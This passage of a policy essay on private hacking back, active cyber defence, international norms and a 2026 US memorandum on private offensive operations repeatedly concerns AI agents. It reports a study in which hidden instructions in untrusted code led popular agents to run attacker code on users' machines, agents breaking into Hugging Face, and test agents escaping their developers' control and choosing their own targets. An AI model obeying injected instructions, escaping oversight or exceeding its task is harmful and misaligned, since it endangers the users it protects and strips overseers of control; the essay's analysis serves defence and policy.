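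The bystanders suffered because they shared suppliers with Blue Security, not because of a mistake about the target. Each new supplier the company turned to for help became a target too. If six of the ten biggest spammers really gave way, deterrence partly worked, but one of the others had enough hijacked computers to make that success worthless. A company can't know beforehand whether its attackers include someone like PharmaMaster.

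A proposed successor called Black Frog would have spread the work across its users' computers so that there was no central server to attack. A critic on CircleID objected that such a network was just as easy to flood and was itself a botnet.

### When both sides use agents

In 2006 people made the decisions, and PharmaMaster took about half an hour to start attacking the blog, while Reshef had two weeks to conclude that he should stop. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign could perform several operations per second. A defender's agent with permission to strike could go through many rounds of attack and counterattack before anyone at the company had read the first alert. Meanwhile, an attacker's agents could work through the company's suppliers one by one, at little extra cost. Hackerbot-claw's encounter with Datadog's AI reviewer didn't escalate like this, but Datadog's defences acted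 only on its own repositories.

Defensive agents also bring a danger that Blue Frog did not, because they have to read what attackers write. *Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, 8 July 2026) introduces an experiment by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf with popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the agents to check whether code from an untrusted source was safe, a use that AI companies often advertise. Instructions hidden in the material made the agents run an attacker's code on the user's machine, which they were supposed to protect. The agents' existing safeguards didn't prevent it.

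Mantis and context bombs exploit this same weakness, with the roles reversed. AI Now Institute argues that developers cannot remove it from current models and that organisations should keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It doubts that human approval helps much, because people under time pressure come to trust the machine or tire of its requests and approve them without checking.

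The experiment shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work against a well-designed system, so it doesn't fully support the advice. An agent that can only read logs on an isolated machine can do little damage if someone misleads it. Hugging Face used a model in roughly this role to decode the evidence of a break-in to its systems, which saved days of work. An agent with permission to attack other people's computers is far more dangerous, because anyone who misleads it can use that permission.

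### Counterstrikes that an attacker can aim

An attacker can direct an automatic counterstrike at an innocent party in two ways. It can plant text that persuades the defender's agent to choose that target, or it can fake the evidence, which works even if the defender uses no AI. In the attack on UltraDNS that Krebs described, the flood consisted of forged requests that seemed to come from other companies' legitimate servers. A program that automatically struck back at the apparent source would have attacked those servers and perhaps cut off still more websites.

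In the deterrence model of Baliga and colleagues, the best party for an attacker to impersonate, other things being equal, is one that is aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify when it does attack. A signal pointing to such a party is very convincing, so the real attacker escapes suspicion. Russian intelligence impersonated North Korea in its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. For AI agents, the obvious candidates would be a developer whose models are known to have escaped before, or an agent with a distinctive way of working.

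The innocent party might then strike back as well. In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues describe how retaliation could spread in this way from one player to the next. They also suggest that attribution errors might keep a conflict from widening, because a player who can't tell who attacked it may not retaliate.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that brake. Suppose every mistaken strike leads on average to *r* further strikes. If *r* is below one, the expected total, including the original, is:

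1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

When most victims are unsure and do nothing, *r* might be 0.2, and one mistake leads to 1.25 strikes in total, on average. If *r* is 0.8, the average is five, and if *r* is one or more, the expected total has no limit. These values are invented, but automatic counterstrikes would clearly raise *r*, because they remove the hesitation that makes the firewall work. Neither TypePad nor Tucows is known to have retaliated in 2006, and the fight still had only its two original sides.

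Requiring a person to approve each strike would help, but less so if AI Now is right about tired and hurried reviewers. Limiting what the agent can do is a firmer safeguard. An agent that can only block connections and suspend accounts on the company's own network can still be tricked into shutting out an innocent customer, but the company can reverse that.

### The case for limited measures

Hoffman and Levite are more optimistic about active defence. In *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (Carnegie Endowment, 2017), they argue that companies will take such measures whatever the law says, so governments should agree on principles for the milder ones. They explicitly exclude hacking back from their recommendations. They also warn that a measure may backfire through human error or the attacker's manipulation, hit an innocent third party, or lead to escalation.

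The argument rests partly on criminology. Situational crime prevention tries to make crime harder, riskier and less rewarding without trying to change the criminals, and its benefits often extend to neighbours who took no precautions. Decoys and false data might do the same online by wasting attackers' time and making stolen files less useful. This kind of deterrence avoids some of the problems in the model because the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker or hurt anyone. It can even work on a rogue agent, which may give up an approach that isn't working even though it would ignore a threat.

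Hoffman and Levite also point to piracy in the Gulf of Aden in the late 2000s. Naval patrols could not protect every ship, so shipowners consulted their insurers and turned to private security. Governments resisted at first, then accepted that these defences were helping to deter attacks. Guards on a ship protect only that ship, so the comparison supports active defence on a company's own network but not hacking back.

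Blue Security complicates the case, since its method was mild by the standards of hacking back. It did not involve breaking into any computers and may even have been legal. It provoked PharmaMaster because it threatened his business. A decoy that wastes an intruder's afternoon is unlikely to provoke a similar reaction, but a trap that ruined a criminal group's income might, even if it operated only inside the defender's network.

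Optimists can also point out that the escalation people feared in cyberspace has rarely occurred. The responses by Conxion in 1999 and Google in 2009 are not known to have provoked larger attacks. States have also mostly shown restraint. The US was very reluctant to retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s that investigators traced to China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that the culprits might have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country posing as China. The first apparent case of a state answering a cyber threat directly with military force came only in 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already in an armed conflict, so the case is weak evidence about whether hacking alone would start one.

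This record is good evidence that a cyberattack doesn't automatically lead to war, but weaker evidence that private counterstrikes are safe. Few private cases are known. A state also has an economy, allies and territory to lose, while PharmaMaster apparently feared losing only his income from spam. And the US held back over Titan Rain because officials had doubts and time to consider them, whereas an automatic counterstrike would leave no room for doubts or time to consider them.

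Governments may also find it harder to stay out of private fights if they have approved one side. After the August 2026 memorandum, Nick Carr, who had run Microsoft's cybercrime intelligence team, warned that very few organisations can reliably identify criminal hackers (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). He thought the new programme could reduce the problem if it improved attribution. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, feared that operations might hit systems linked to a foreign state and lead to conflict between governments. An article in Just Security adds that the memorandum does not exclude operations run by AI agents. If such an agent damaged the wrong country's network, that country would have reason to blame the US government for directing the operation, as well as a company or a faulty program.

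## International norms and the legitimacy of private force

International law partly determines whether a country harmed by a private company's cyber operation can hold that company's government responsible. Governments, companies and civil society groups have also agreed on looser rules, called norms. In 2021, a group of United Nations experts described norms as voluntary, non-binding standards that reflect what the international community expects of states. A treaty binds every state that joins it, and a breach gives the other members a legal claim. A state that ignores a norm may face criticism or lose partners, but it doesn't owe reparation for that alone.

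The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, requires its members to criminalise unauthorised access. Couzigou (2020), in *Hacking-Back by Private Companies and the Rule of Law*, notes that the convention's explanatory report allows for self-defence and necessity as possible justifications, a rare international suggestion of a private right to respond. But none of the 65 states that had joined by March 2020 had interpreted this as permission to hack back.

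### What the norms say about private actors

In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. The UN General Assembly then called by consensus on all members to be guided by them. A later group reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and explained them in more detail. A working group open to every UN member confirmed them again in July 2025.

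These norms apply to governments and don't specify what companies may do. Under the most relevant one, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. The 2021 report adds that states must not use proxies to commit such acts, and should seek to ensure that non-state actors don't commit them from their territory. A government therefore breaks a firm rule if it hires hackers to commit these acts, but only falls short of an expectation if it fails to stop private hackers from committing them.

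President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. It is open to companies and civil society as well as states. The eighth of its nine principles, reproduced in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber Hygiene Compendium* (2020), asks supporters to take steps against hacking back by non-state actors, including companies, "for their own purposes or those of other non-state actors". This wording does not cover a company that hacks on behalf of a government.

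More than 50 states endorsed the Paris Call at its launch, according to the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on cyberspace*. The Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* lists 81 states and 706 companies. The United States and the European Union joined in November 2021, but China and Russia had not signed by then, according to Nextgov's *US, EU Join French President’s Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2021).

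The US endorsed the Paris Call with reservations. In *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security*, Price (2021), speaking for the State Department, said that the endorsement did not change US policy. The department called the wording "broadly framed," read it as consistent with existing US obligations, and insisted that only states can develop norms for states. The US thus promised little that its law did not already require, and a later government could drop the commitment without formally withdrawing from anything.

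The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 140 technology firms, also backs the Paris Call's eighth principle. Its *Advancing cyber hygiene and speaking out on hack backs* says that law enforcement is mainly the job of governments and that vigilante justice should be discouraged. But the coalition finds the principle ambiguous. On the Paris Call website, it asks for clear limits on intent, authority and intrusiveness, so that a ban does not prohibit useful work such as authorised penetration tests.

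The broadest text is *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of 28 former officials, engineers and academics from 16 countries. It says that non-state actors should not carry out offensive cyber operations and that states should prevent such operations and respond if they occur. It counts any action outside the defender's own network as offensive, whatever the intention, which is close to Nuala O'Connor's test of unauthorised access. The commission hoped to restrain companies that might otherwise hit a hospital or a cloud customer whose systems an attacker had passed through. It did not expect to influence criminals.

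The Dutch and French governments supported the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, and their foreign ministers helped to launch its report, but no state voted on its norm against private offensive operations. The commission also became more cautious about the law. Its *Additional Note to the Norm Against Offensive Cyber Operations by Non-State Actors* (2018) said that a state authorising such operations would breach international law in most cases. A year later, the commission wrote only that such a state would risk breaching it.

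There is no universal norm against private hacking back. In comments on a draft UN report, France itself described the 11 UN norms as universally endorsed, and the Paris Call's principles as widely supported but not yet backed by consensus.

### Why only states may take countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's wrong. For instance, the injured state may suspend a treaty obligation it owes to the responsible state. The only permitted purpose is to make that state stop or repair the damage, so punishment is excluded. A countermeasure must also be proportionate and may not involve armed force or violate fundamental rights. Within these limits, a state may carry one out by hacking.

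Companies have no right to take countermeasures under international law because the rules on countermeasures govern relations between states and, in part, international organisations. A state that takes a countermeasure suspends an obligation it owes to another state. If it has blamed the wrong state, it has itself broken international law and is responsible for the breach. A company generally has no such obligations to suspend, and a country injured by its actions would have to take the matter up with the company's government.

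The closest analogy Couzigou finds for a private right to pursue attackers online is in the law of the sea. A state may pursue a foreign ship beyond its waters if it has good reason to think the ship broke its laws there. But only warships, military aircraft and other marked government craft may do this, and they must stop when the ship enters the territorial waters of its own or a third country. Even if companies had a similar right online, it would not let them pursue an attacker onto a server in another country.

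Couzigou finds that international law directly prohibits private hacking back only in extreme cases, such as when it amounts to a war crime. Ordinary hacking back is instead a crime under national law.

### When a state answers for private hackers

A company's act counts as the state's own if the state has given the company governmental powers, or if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which means control over the particular operation. Paying a security firm or sharing information with it is not enough. *Scenario 14*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes a looser test from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that test, a state is responsible for a group's acts if the group is organised and the state both supports it and helps plan its operations.

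Another rule resembles the argument from oversight lag. A state can be responsible for what private people do when they exercise governmental authority "in the absence or default of the official authorities" and the circumstances call for it. The usual example is residents who keep public services running after officials have fled. The rule doesn't fit a company that defends its own database, because the company isn't exercising governmental authority and police who would need a day to respond are not absent. If a company did persuade a court that it had acted in place of the police, it would also make its own government responsible for the damage.

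A state can also be at fault for failing to stop an attack that it did not order. According to Couzigou, this duty of due diligence applies if three conditions hold:

1. The state knew or should have known about the operation.
2. The operation would have been internationally wrongful if the state had carried it out.
3. It causes significant harm.

The United Nations experts expect a state to take reasonable steps within its capacity, but not to monitor everything on its territory. The victim's government should notify the state where the attack originates, and that state should acknowledge the notice and help establish what happened. An attack from a state's territory does not by itself make that state responsible.

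It is unclear how far due diligence binds states online. Couzigou treats it as an obligation, relying on a 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters, whereas the UN experts' expectations are voluntary norms. The difference matters because a state may take countermeasures only against a breach of law. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace agrees with Couzigou and suggests that a hacked company could ask its own government to invoke the duty. The company cannot normally force its government to do so.

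### A server in one country and a developer in another

Suppose a Canadian company finds an AI agent copying its files. A Japanese company built the agent and lost control of it during a test, and the agent now runs on a rented server in Brazil. The Canadian company breaks into the server and disables the agent. This probably breaks the criminal law of both Canada and Brazil. The table shows how international law and the UN norms would apply to the three governments.

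| State | Connection | When it would be responsible | What the norms expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Home of the company that struck back | If it instructed the company, or knew of the strike and failed to take reasonable steps | Notify Brazil and Japan of the original intrusion, and investigate the strike if Brazil complains |
| Brazil | Location of the server | If it knew of the intrusion and failed to take reasonable steps | Acknowledge Canada's notice and help to stop the agent |
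| Japan | Home of the agent's developer | If it directed the test attack, or knew of it and failed to take reasonable steps | Acknowledge the notice and look into the developer's conduct |

Brazil and Japan had probably done nothing wrong when the company struck, because their governments are unlikely to have known about the agent. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a government can hardly be expected to find out before the developer does. Even Canada would therefore have had no ground for a countermeasure, so extending the right to companies would not have helped this company. If Japan had been at fault, that still would not have justified damaging a server in Brazil.

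Brazil's complaint against Canada would also be weak if the strike took a few minutes and nobody had warned the Canadian authorities. It would be much stronger if Canada had announced that it would not prosecute such cases, or had ignored earlier complaints. Brazil would also have to show that disabling the server would have been wrongful if Canada had done it. States disagree about how much damage a remote operation must cause before it violates another country's sovereignty. Disabling one idle machine might not be enough, but disabling a server that kept a hospital running probably would be.

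### Europe's position

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), published two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that agents make state responsibility harder to establish. The existing rules assume that people control an operation and that investigators can connect their intentions to a state, but an agent may choose its own targets or go beyond its original task. The paper accepts that a state remains responsible for the operations it deploys, so the difficulty is mainly in proving that responsibility. A government could say that an agent had acted on its own, and other countries might struggle to disprove the claim.

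The US and Europe appear to be moving apart on cyber operations. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 treats offensive operations as a more routine tool and promotes AI agents for defence and disruption, while US policy gives private companies a larger part in government-supported operations. The EU relies on regulation, resilience and legal restraint. Cloud and security companies that work on both sides of the Atlantic could therefore breach European data-protection or cybersecurity law by helping an American operation. Attackers and defenders might also route operations through European companies' equipment without the companies' knowledge.

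The EU's AI Act leaves gaps. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its main checks also concern a product's design and its entry to the market, whereas an agent may start to misbehave months later in somebody else's network. Csernatoni and Pawlak want operators to log what their agents do and be able to suspend them. They also want clear legal authority for cutting hostile actors off from computing power, hosting and payment services. Public bodies could then order the kind of cut-offs that AI providers and hosts now make on their own initiative.

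The paper proposes international rules that would ban autonomous operations against civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems, and require political approval for other high-risk uses. It concedes that defence may have to be partly automated, and calls the control of defensive agents a largely unexplored question. The paper comes from an EU-funded project but does not state EU policy.

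### Does private enforcement erode legitimacy?

An act can be unlawful and still seem legitimate to many people, partly because "legitimate" has two meanings. It can mean that an enforcer has a right to act, which is a moral or legal judgement, or that people accept the enforcer as having that right, which a survey can measure. The Dutch train passengers who said they understood Ann's attack on a shoplifter showed some acceptance, but that did not give her a right to attack.

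Critics argue that private enforcement erodes the legitimacy of the state and its laws. Couzigou starts from the same social contract as Patrick Lin, but fears that letting companies hack back will put the state's own role in question. The critics' argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

One objection to private enforcement is that it has no neutral judge. A company that strikes back decides who attacked it, how good the evidence is and how much damage is fair, while it is angry or losing money. Couzigou would require clear and convincing evidence of the attacker's identity and doubts that companies would wait for it. States that take countermeasures also judge their own cases, so the stronger objection is that nobody checks a company's decision afterwards. Another government can protest against a countermeasure, whereas the owner of a disabled server may never learn who disabled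 it.

The critics also say that companies have no duty to explain themselves. Google's 2010 announcement did not mention the server in Taiwan that its staff had reportedly entered. Governments keep their cyber operations secret too, though in a democracy a court or parliament may eventually examine them. This problem is easier to fix than the lack of a judge, because a law could require companies to report what they do. Some AI providers already publish how many accounts they ban and how many appeals succeed.

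Access to force is also unequal, since large technology companies can investigate and strike back while a small firm or a town council cannot. AI could narrow that gap by doing the skilled work, but the strongest models have not been equally available. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, and that a US export order later required it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models.

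Wealthy people already buy better locks and lawyers, so inequality alone does not make self-help wrong. But a counterstrike can hurt other people. Hospitals, councils and small utilities have fewer resources to secure their systems, so attackers can hijack them more easily. These organizations could be among the most likely to suffer from someone else's counterstrike, yet be unable to strike back.

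The remaining premise is that private enforcement takes pressure off the state. If the most influential companies can protect themselves, they may stop demanding better policing for everyone. This is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Hoffman and Nyikos see the lower pressure as a benefit because governments would have less reason to escalate their own responses to cyberattacks.

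The first three premises make a good case that a company usually lacks the right to strike back. They don't show that people will think less of the state if a company does so anyway. The Latin American survey linked support for vigilantism to distrust of institutions, but could not show which came first. A state may lose acceptance because it fails to protect people, and vigilantism may then follow.

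### Can a state that fails to protect still forbid?

Like their critics, defenders of self-help can appeal to the social contract. They say that a state that has failed to protect victims has lost the standing to punish them for protecting themselves. Couzigou's own account gives this some support, since she says that a state breaches the contract when it is unable to protect the people on its territory.

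A ban on hacking back protects other people as well as the state's authority. The owner of the Brazilian server has broken no promise to the Canadian company. Canada's failure to protect the company may give the company a claim against Canada, and perhaps give a judge reason to be lenient, but it does not remove the owner's right to be left alone. The failure is usually partial, since courts and investigators can still help after the first hours of an attack.

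This answer is weaker if a counterstrike harms only the attacker, particularly in a country that knowingly shelters criminals, because such a country has little standing to complain. International law leaves the response to the victim's government. If that government chooses to do nothing for diplomatic reasons, the victim may have no remedy. That is unjust, but a victim seldom knows during an attack that a counterstrike would harm nobody else.

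### The IT Army of Ukraine

Ukraine's volunteer hackers are a hard case for the critics because so many people approved of them. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited volunteers to join an "IT Army". A public Telegram channel listed Russian targets, including government sites, banks and companies. The channel soon had around 300,000 subscribers, though nobody knows how many took part. Most attacks flooded websites with traffic.

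Many of the volunteers lived outside Ukraine and probably broke the law where they lived. Western governments did little to stop them, even though under UN norms states should not knowingly allow wrongful acts from their territory. The Paris Call's eighth principle, as worded, hardly covers the volunteers, because they were acting for a state's purposes.

Ukraine may be responsible for attacks on targets that its officials selected, because the volunteers were arguably following instructions. Attacks on targets that volunteers chose themselves are harder to attribute to Ukraine. The looser test of control applies only to organised groups, and a channel that anyone can join may not be one.

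The public widely accepted the IT Army as legitimate, at least in countries that supported Ukraine, but its right to act is less certain. Ukraine had a right to defend itself against invasion, but that right does not automatically pass to a student volunteering from Berlin, and it does not make a Russian bank's customers a lawful target. In October 2023, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime, the first of which bans attacks on civilian objects. The IT Army told the BBC that it would try to follow them.

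Killnet, a pro-Russian group that had claimed attacks on Western hospitals' websites, gave a similar assurance. Its supporters also believed they were defending their country. People who approved of one group and condemned the other were mostly judging the cause, since both groups were civilians attacking civilian websites without court approval. Such approval can't show that volunteers have a general right to use force.

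The case counts against a simple version of the erosion argument, because there is no clear sign that the volunteers weakened Ukrainians' acceptance of their state. But that state had asked for their help, and 141 countries had condemned their enemy in the General Assembly. A company that strikes back at an AI agent could rarely claim such approval. If Hugging Face had struck back in July 2026, it would have had neither a government's invitation nor an enemy condemned by other countries, and for most of that month it did not know who its attacker was.

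## Private enforcement with public permission

A company that is not allowed to strike back on its own can still ask a court or government to approve action against an attacker. The court or government then decides whether the evidence is good enough, which answers the objection that the victim is judging its own case. But asking takes time, and official approval does not protect people who share a server or web address with the target.

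### Court orders against criminal infrastructure

Microsoft has used the American civil courts against botnets since February 2010, when a federal judge in Virginia let it cut off 277 web addresses that controlled Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. The company sues the unknown operators under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, trademark law and the common law of trespass. It asks for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, because they could move their servers if warned. The order normally lasts at most 14 days. The defendants can then object at a hearing, but criminals rarely appear.

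The companies that manage web addresses then have to point the criminals' addresses at servers that Microsoft controls. Infected computers connect to those servers and get no further commands. Microsoft doesn't enter anyone's machine. However, the criminals keep their organisation and rebuild within weeks, according to PostQuantum's *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*. This critique is by a security specialist who spent 11 years advising governments against private offensive hacking.

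The method went badly wrong in 2014. No-IP, a service of the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gave fixed names to computers whose internet addresses kept changing, such as home cameras and small office servers. Criminals also used it to communicate with infected machines. Microsoft applied for an order on 19 June, a federal judge granted it a week later, and on 30 June Microsoft took over 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 malicious names and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the load. No-IP said about 1.8 million customers lost service.

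Microsoft blamed a technical error and gave the domains back within days. In a settlement on 9 July, it accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP said it would have removed the malicious names itself if Microsoft had asked. The judge heard only from Microsoft before signing the order, and so could not consider that claim.

A court order therefore doesn't prevent harm to bystanders, but it gives them a way to seek a remedy afterwards. Vitalwerks knew who had taken its domains and on what grounds, and the dispute was over in less than two weeks. Federal rules also normally require the party that obtains such an order to post security, which can compensate anyone the court has wrongly restrained. When a company secretly disables a server, the owner doesn't know who did it or why, and has no security to claim against.

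### A shopping agent before the Ninth Circuit

Amazon's suit against Perplexity concerns an agent that is unwelcome but not criminal. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to give its agent a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025.

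On 9 March 2026 a district court granted the preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The federal appeal court for the western states paused the injunction and then, on 4 August, overturned it.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit concluded that the customer, with the agent's help, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or its California counterpart. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges also thought an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology.

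On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. As of late September the suit was continuing, with no injunction keeping Comet out.

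Amazon is therefore left with blocking, the mildest form of self-help, which works only if Amazon can distinguish an agent from a customer. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them, which involved an assistant, Comet's, that cannot operate without a user's direction. An agent that escapes during a test has no customer whose permission it could rely on, so its developer would probably get little help from this decision.

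### Letters of marque and Google's disruption unit

American courts can do little about a gang in a country that ignores their orders. Some politicians therefore want to revive letters of marque, which once licensed private shipowners to capture enemy vessels and profit from them. The US Constitution lets Congress grant these letters. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president commission private parties to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad. The bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and got no further.

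Privateers are not an encouraging precedent. Their letters of marque defined targets broadly, by flag, and privateers often seized neutral ships, which led to decades of litigation. Britain, France and other powers renounced the practice in 1856. The PostQuantum critique suggests that governments had found privateers more expensive to police than they were worth.

The old system at least offered some protection against mistakes. A privateer could not lawfully sell a captured ship until a prize court had ruled on the capture. An American statute of 1812 also made shipowners post a bond of $5,000 or $10,000 to cover damage done in breach of their instructions.

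Google's approach needs no new law. It announced a disruption unit in August 2025, and in January 2026 it took down a proxy network, a service that hides the source of traffic by relaying it through other people's devices. A court approved the takedown, according to Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*. This was more cautious than Google's reported response to the 2009 intrusion.

In March 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted companies to share information so that the government could respond, and that he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, according to Nextgov/FCW's *National cyber director doesn’t envision industry doing offensive hacking* (2026). Five months later the president signed a memorandum that gives companies a much larger role.

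### What the August 2026 memorandum says

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders a programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The programme covers surveillance operations, which collect information by secretly entering a system without its owner's permission, and effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. The memorandum goes well beyond the failed bills of 2017 and 2019, which would not have let victims destroy other people's data.

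The official justification resembles the argument from oversight lag. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* says that American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. It blames outdated rules, poor coordination and a lack of consequences for criminals.

Only private US companies can take part. They must pass vetting of their staff, premises, skills and record in cyber operations, and sign a contract with one of the two departments. The directors must keep participation open to small firms as well as large ones, and review each company at least once a year. A hacked hospital that doesn't qualify cannot act for itself, but it can pass its evidence to a participating company under a commercial agreement, and that company can propose an operation.

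The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. It is less clear who does the hacking. ComplexDiscovery notes that one passage describes companies conducting operations, while another refers to operations by the two departments' own personnel. A company that only builds tools and suggests targets runs far less risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than one that enters a foreign server.

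The departments can choose to require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The bond may make a small contractor careful, but unlike the privateers' bonds, it offers nothing to bystanders, because the memorandum doesn't promise the money to anyone the company has harmed.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. To judge what is likely, they need to know what else runs on the target, and often nobody knows this about a hijacked machine. Closing an innocent foreign firm for a week would normally fall below this threshold.

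A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval must stop, follow procedures to minimise the intrusion and notify the programme at once. The memorandum's examples of exceeding approval are accidentally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States or a computer that a US person controls. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Jason Kikta of the security company Automox objects that this rule guards only against accidents. A separate clause, however, requires any necessary authorisation, including a judge's, before an operation deliberately targets a US person. Nothing in the public text requires anyone to inform a foreign bystander or repair the damage.

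The targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against American interests. A group is exempt if it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under that government's direction, but officials are to assume that a group is not exempt unless clear intelligence shows that it is.

Readers disagree about which groups this exempts. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the memorandum as forbidding operations against any state-associated group. The PostQuantum critique argues that a group working for a state only part of the time can still be targeted. Its example is i-Soon, a Chinese contractor whose employees the US indicted in March 2025 for hacking both on government orders and on their own initiative. The word "wholly" supports the second reading.

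DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that such groups are common, particularly in Russia, where it is hard to distinguish criminals from the government. CSIS estimates that it could take months of intelligence work to establish whom a group works for. The presumption avoids that delay by letting an operation go ahead before this is known, so the programme may hit a state's proxy and leave diplomats to deal with the result.

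### Which agents it covers

The memorandum does not mention AI agents, so whether the programme can act against one depends on who runs the agent. The table applies the memorandum's public text to the kinds of agent a victim might face.

| Where the agent comes from | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign extortion gang | Yes | This is the intended target |
| A foreign gang that sometimes works for a state | Yes, as written | The state does not wholly direct it |
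| A foreign intelligence service | No, if clear intelligence shows the link | Part of a government |
| Criminals in the United States | No | Not a foreign group |
| A foreign developer's runaway test | Doubtful | The developer may not have committed a crime |
| A US developer's runaway test | No | Neither foreign nor a criminal group |
| An agent with no operator left | Probably not | No group to target |

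The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company that had not wanted the break-in, so the programme would not have covered them even if it had existed then. Hugging Face did not know this during the week of 13 July. If it had given its evidence to a participating company, and that company had proposed an operation against a suspected foreign gang, the presumption would not have helped, because it concerns a group's ties to a government, not whether the group is foreign.

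If officials had approved the operation anyway, its most likely target would have been the hijacked application on Modal's servers. Modal is an American company, so the contractor would have had to stop and report itself once it discovered whose servers it was on. The programme also could not have acted in time to prevent the break-in, because the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, too little time to identify a target, draw up a proposal and obtain written approval.

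Faster approval would leave officials less time to coordinate. Nick Leiserson, on the Institute for Security and Technology's panel, noted that officials have to check whether a proposed operation would disrupt an investigation or another agency's work. That check uses up the time private companies were supposed to save. He thinks the design can offer speed or coordination but not both. The memorandum calls for automating the programme's procedures where appropriate, but it doesn't specify which decisions a person must make.

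Victims of rogue agents therefore still rely on their own defences, the agent's host and the courts. The memorandum confirms that companies may continue any defensive measures that were already lawful.

### Slow progress and wary companies

The two directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish the operating procedures. Four days after the deadline, the administration was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay companies or protect them, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A first status report is due within the government by 8 February 2027. The memorandum doesn't require the procedures or the report to be made public, and a classified annex governs much of the workflow, so outsiders may not learn when the first operation takes place.

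*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that the press quickly called the participants "cyber privateers". Privateers knew they would be paid from what they captured, but the memorandum doesn't offer companies a share of what they recover. CSIS recommends starting with a pilot programme, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That would make it urgent to decide who keeps the proceeds.

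Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts that large firms will join. *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (Bailey 2026) argues that executives of companies able to act at scale won't accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. On the August panel, Bailey explained that the memorandum creates no new legal authority and cannot override the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company is protected only while it follows the government's directions exactly, and the US government cannot shield it from foreign courts.

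The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by American law enforcement agencies, and the memorandum uses the exemption's wording. It is unsettled how far the exemption protects a contractor, or which existing power would let law enforcement destroy a foreign system. Certain laws let service providers take steps to protect themselves, but Bailey warns that a provider may lose those powers when it acts for the government.

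WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) points out that existing rules allow the government to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. An indemnity can cover a company's damages but can't protect its engineers from imprisonment abroad. CSIS adds that companies fear violence against their staff, because the administration also counts Mexican drug cartels among transnational criminal organisations.

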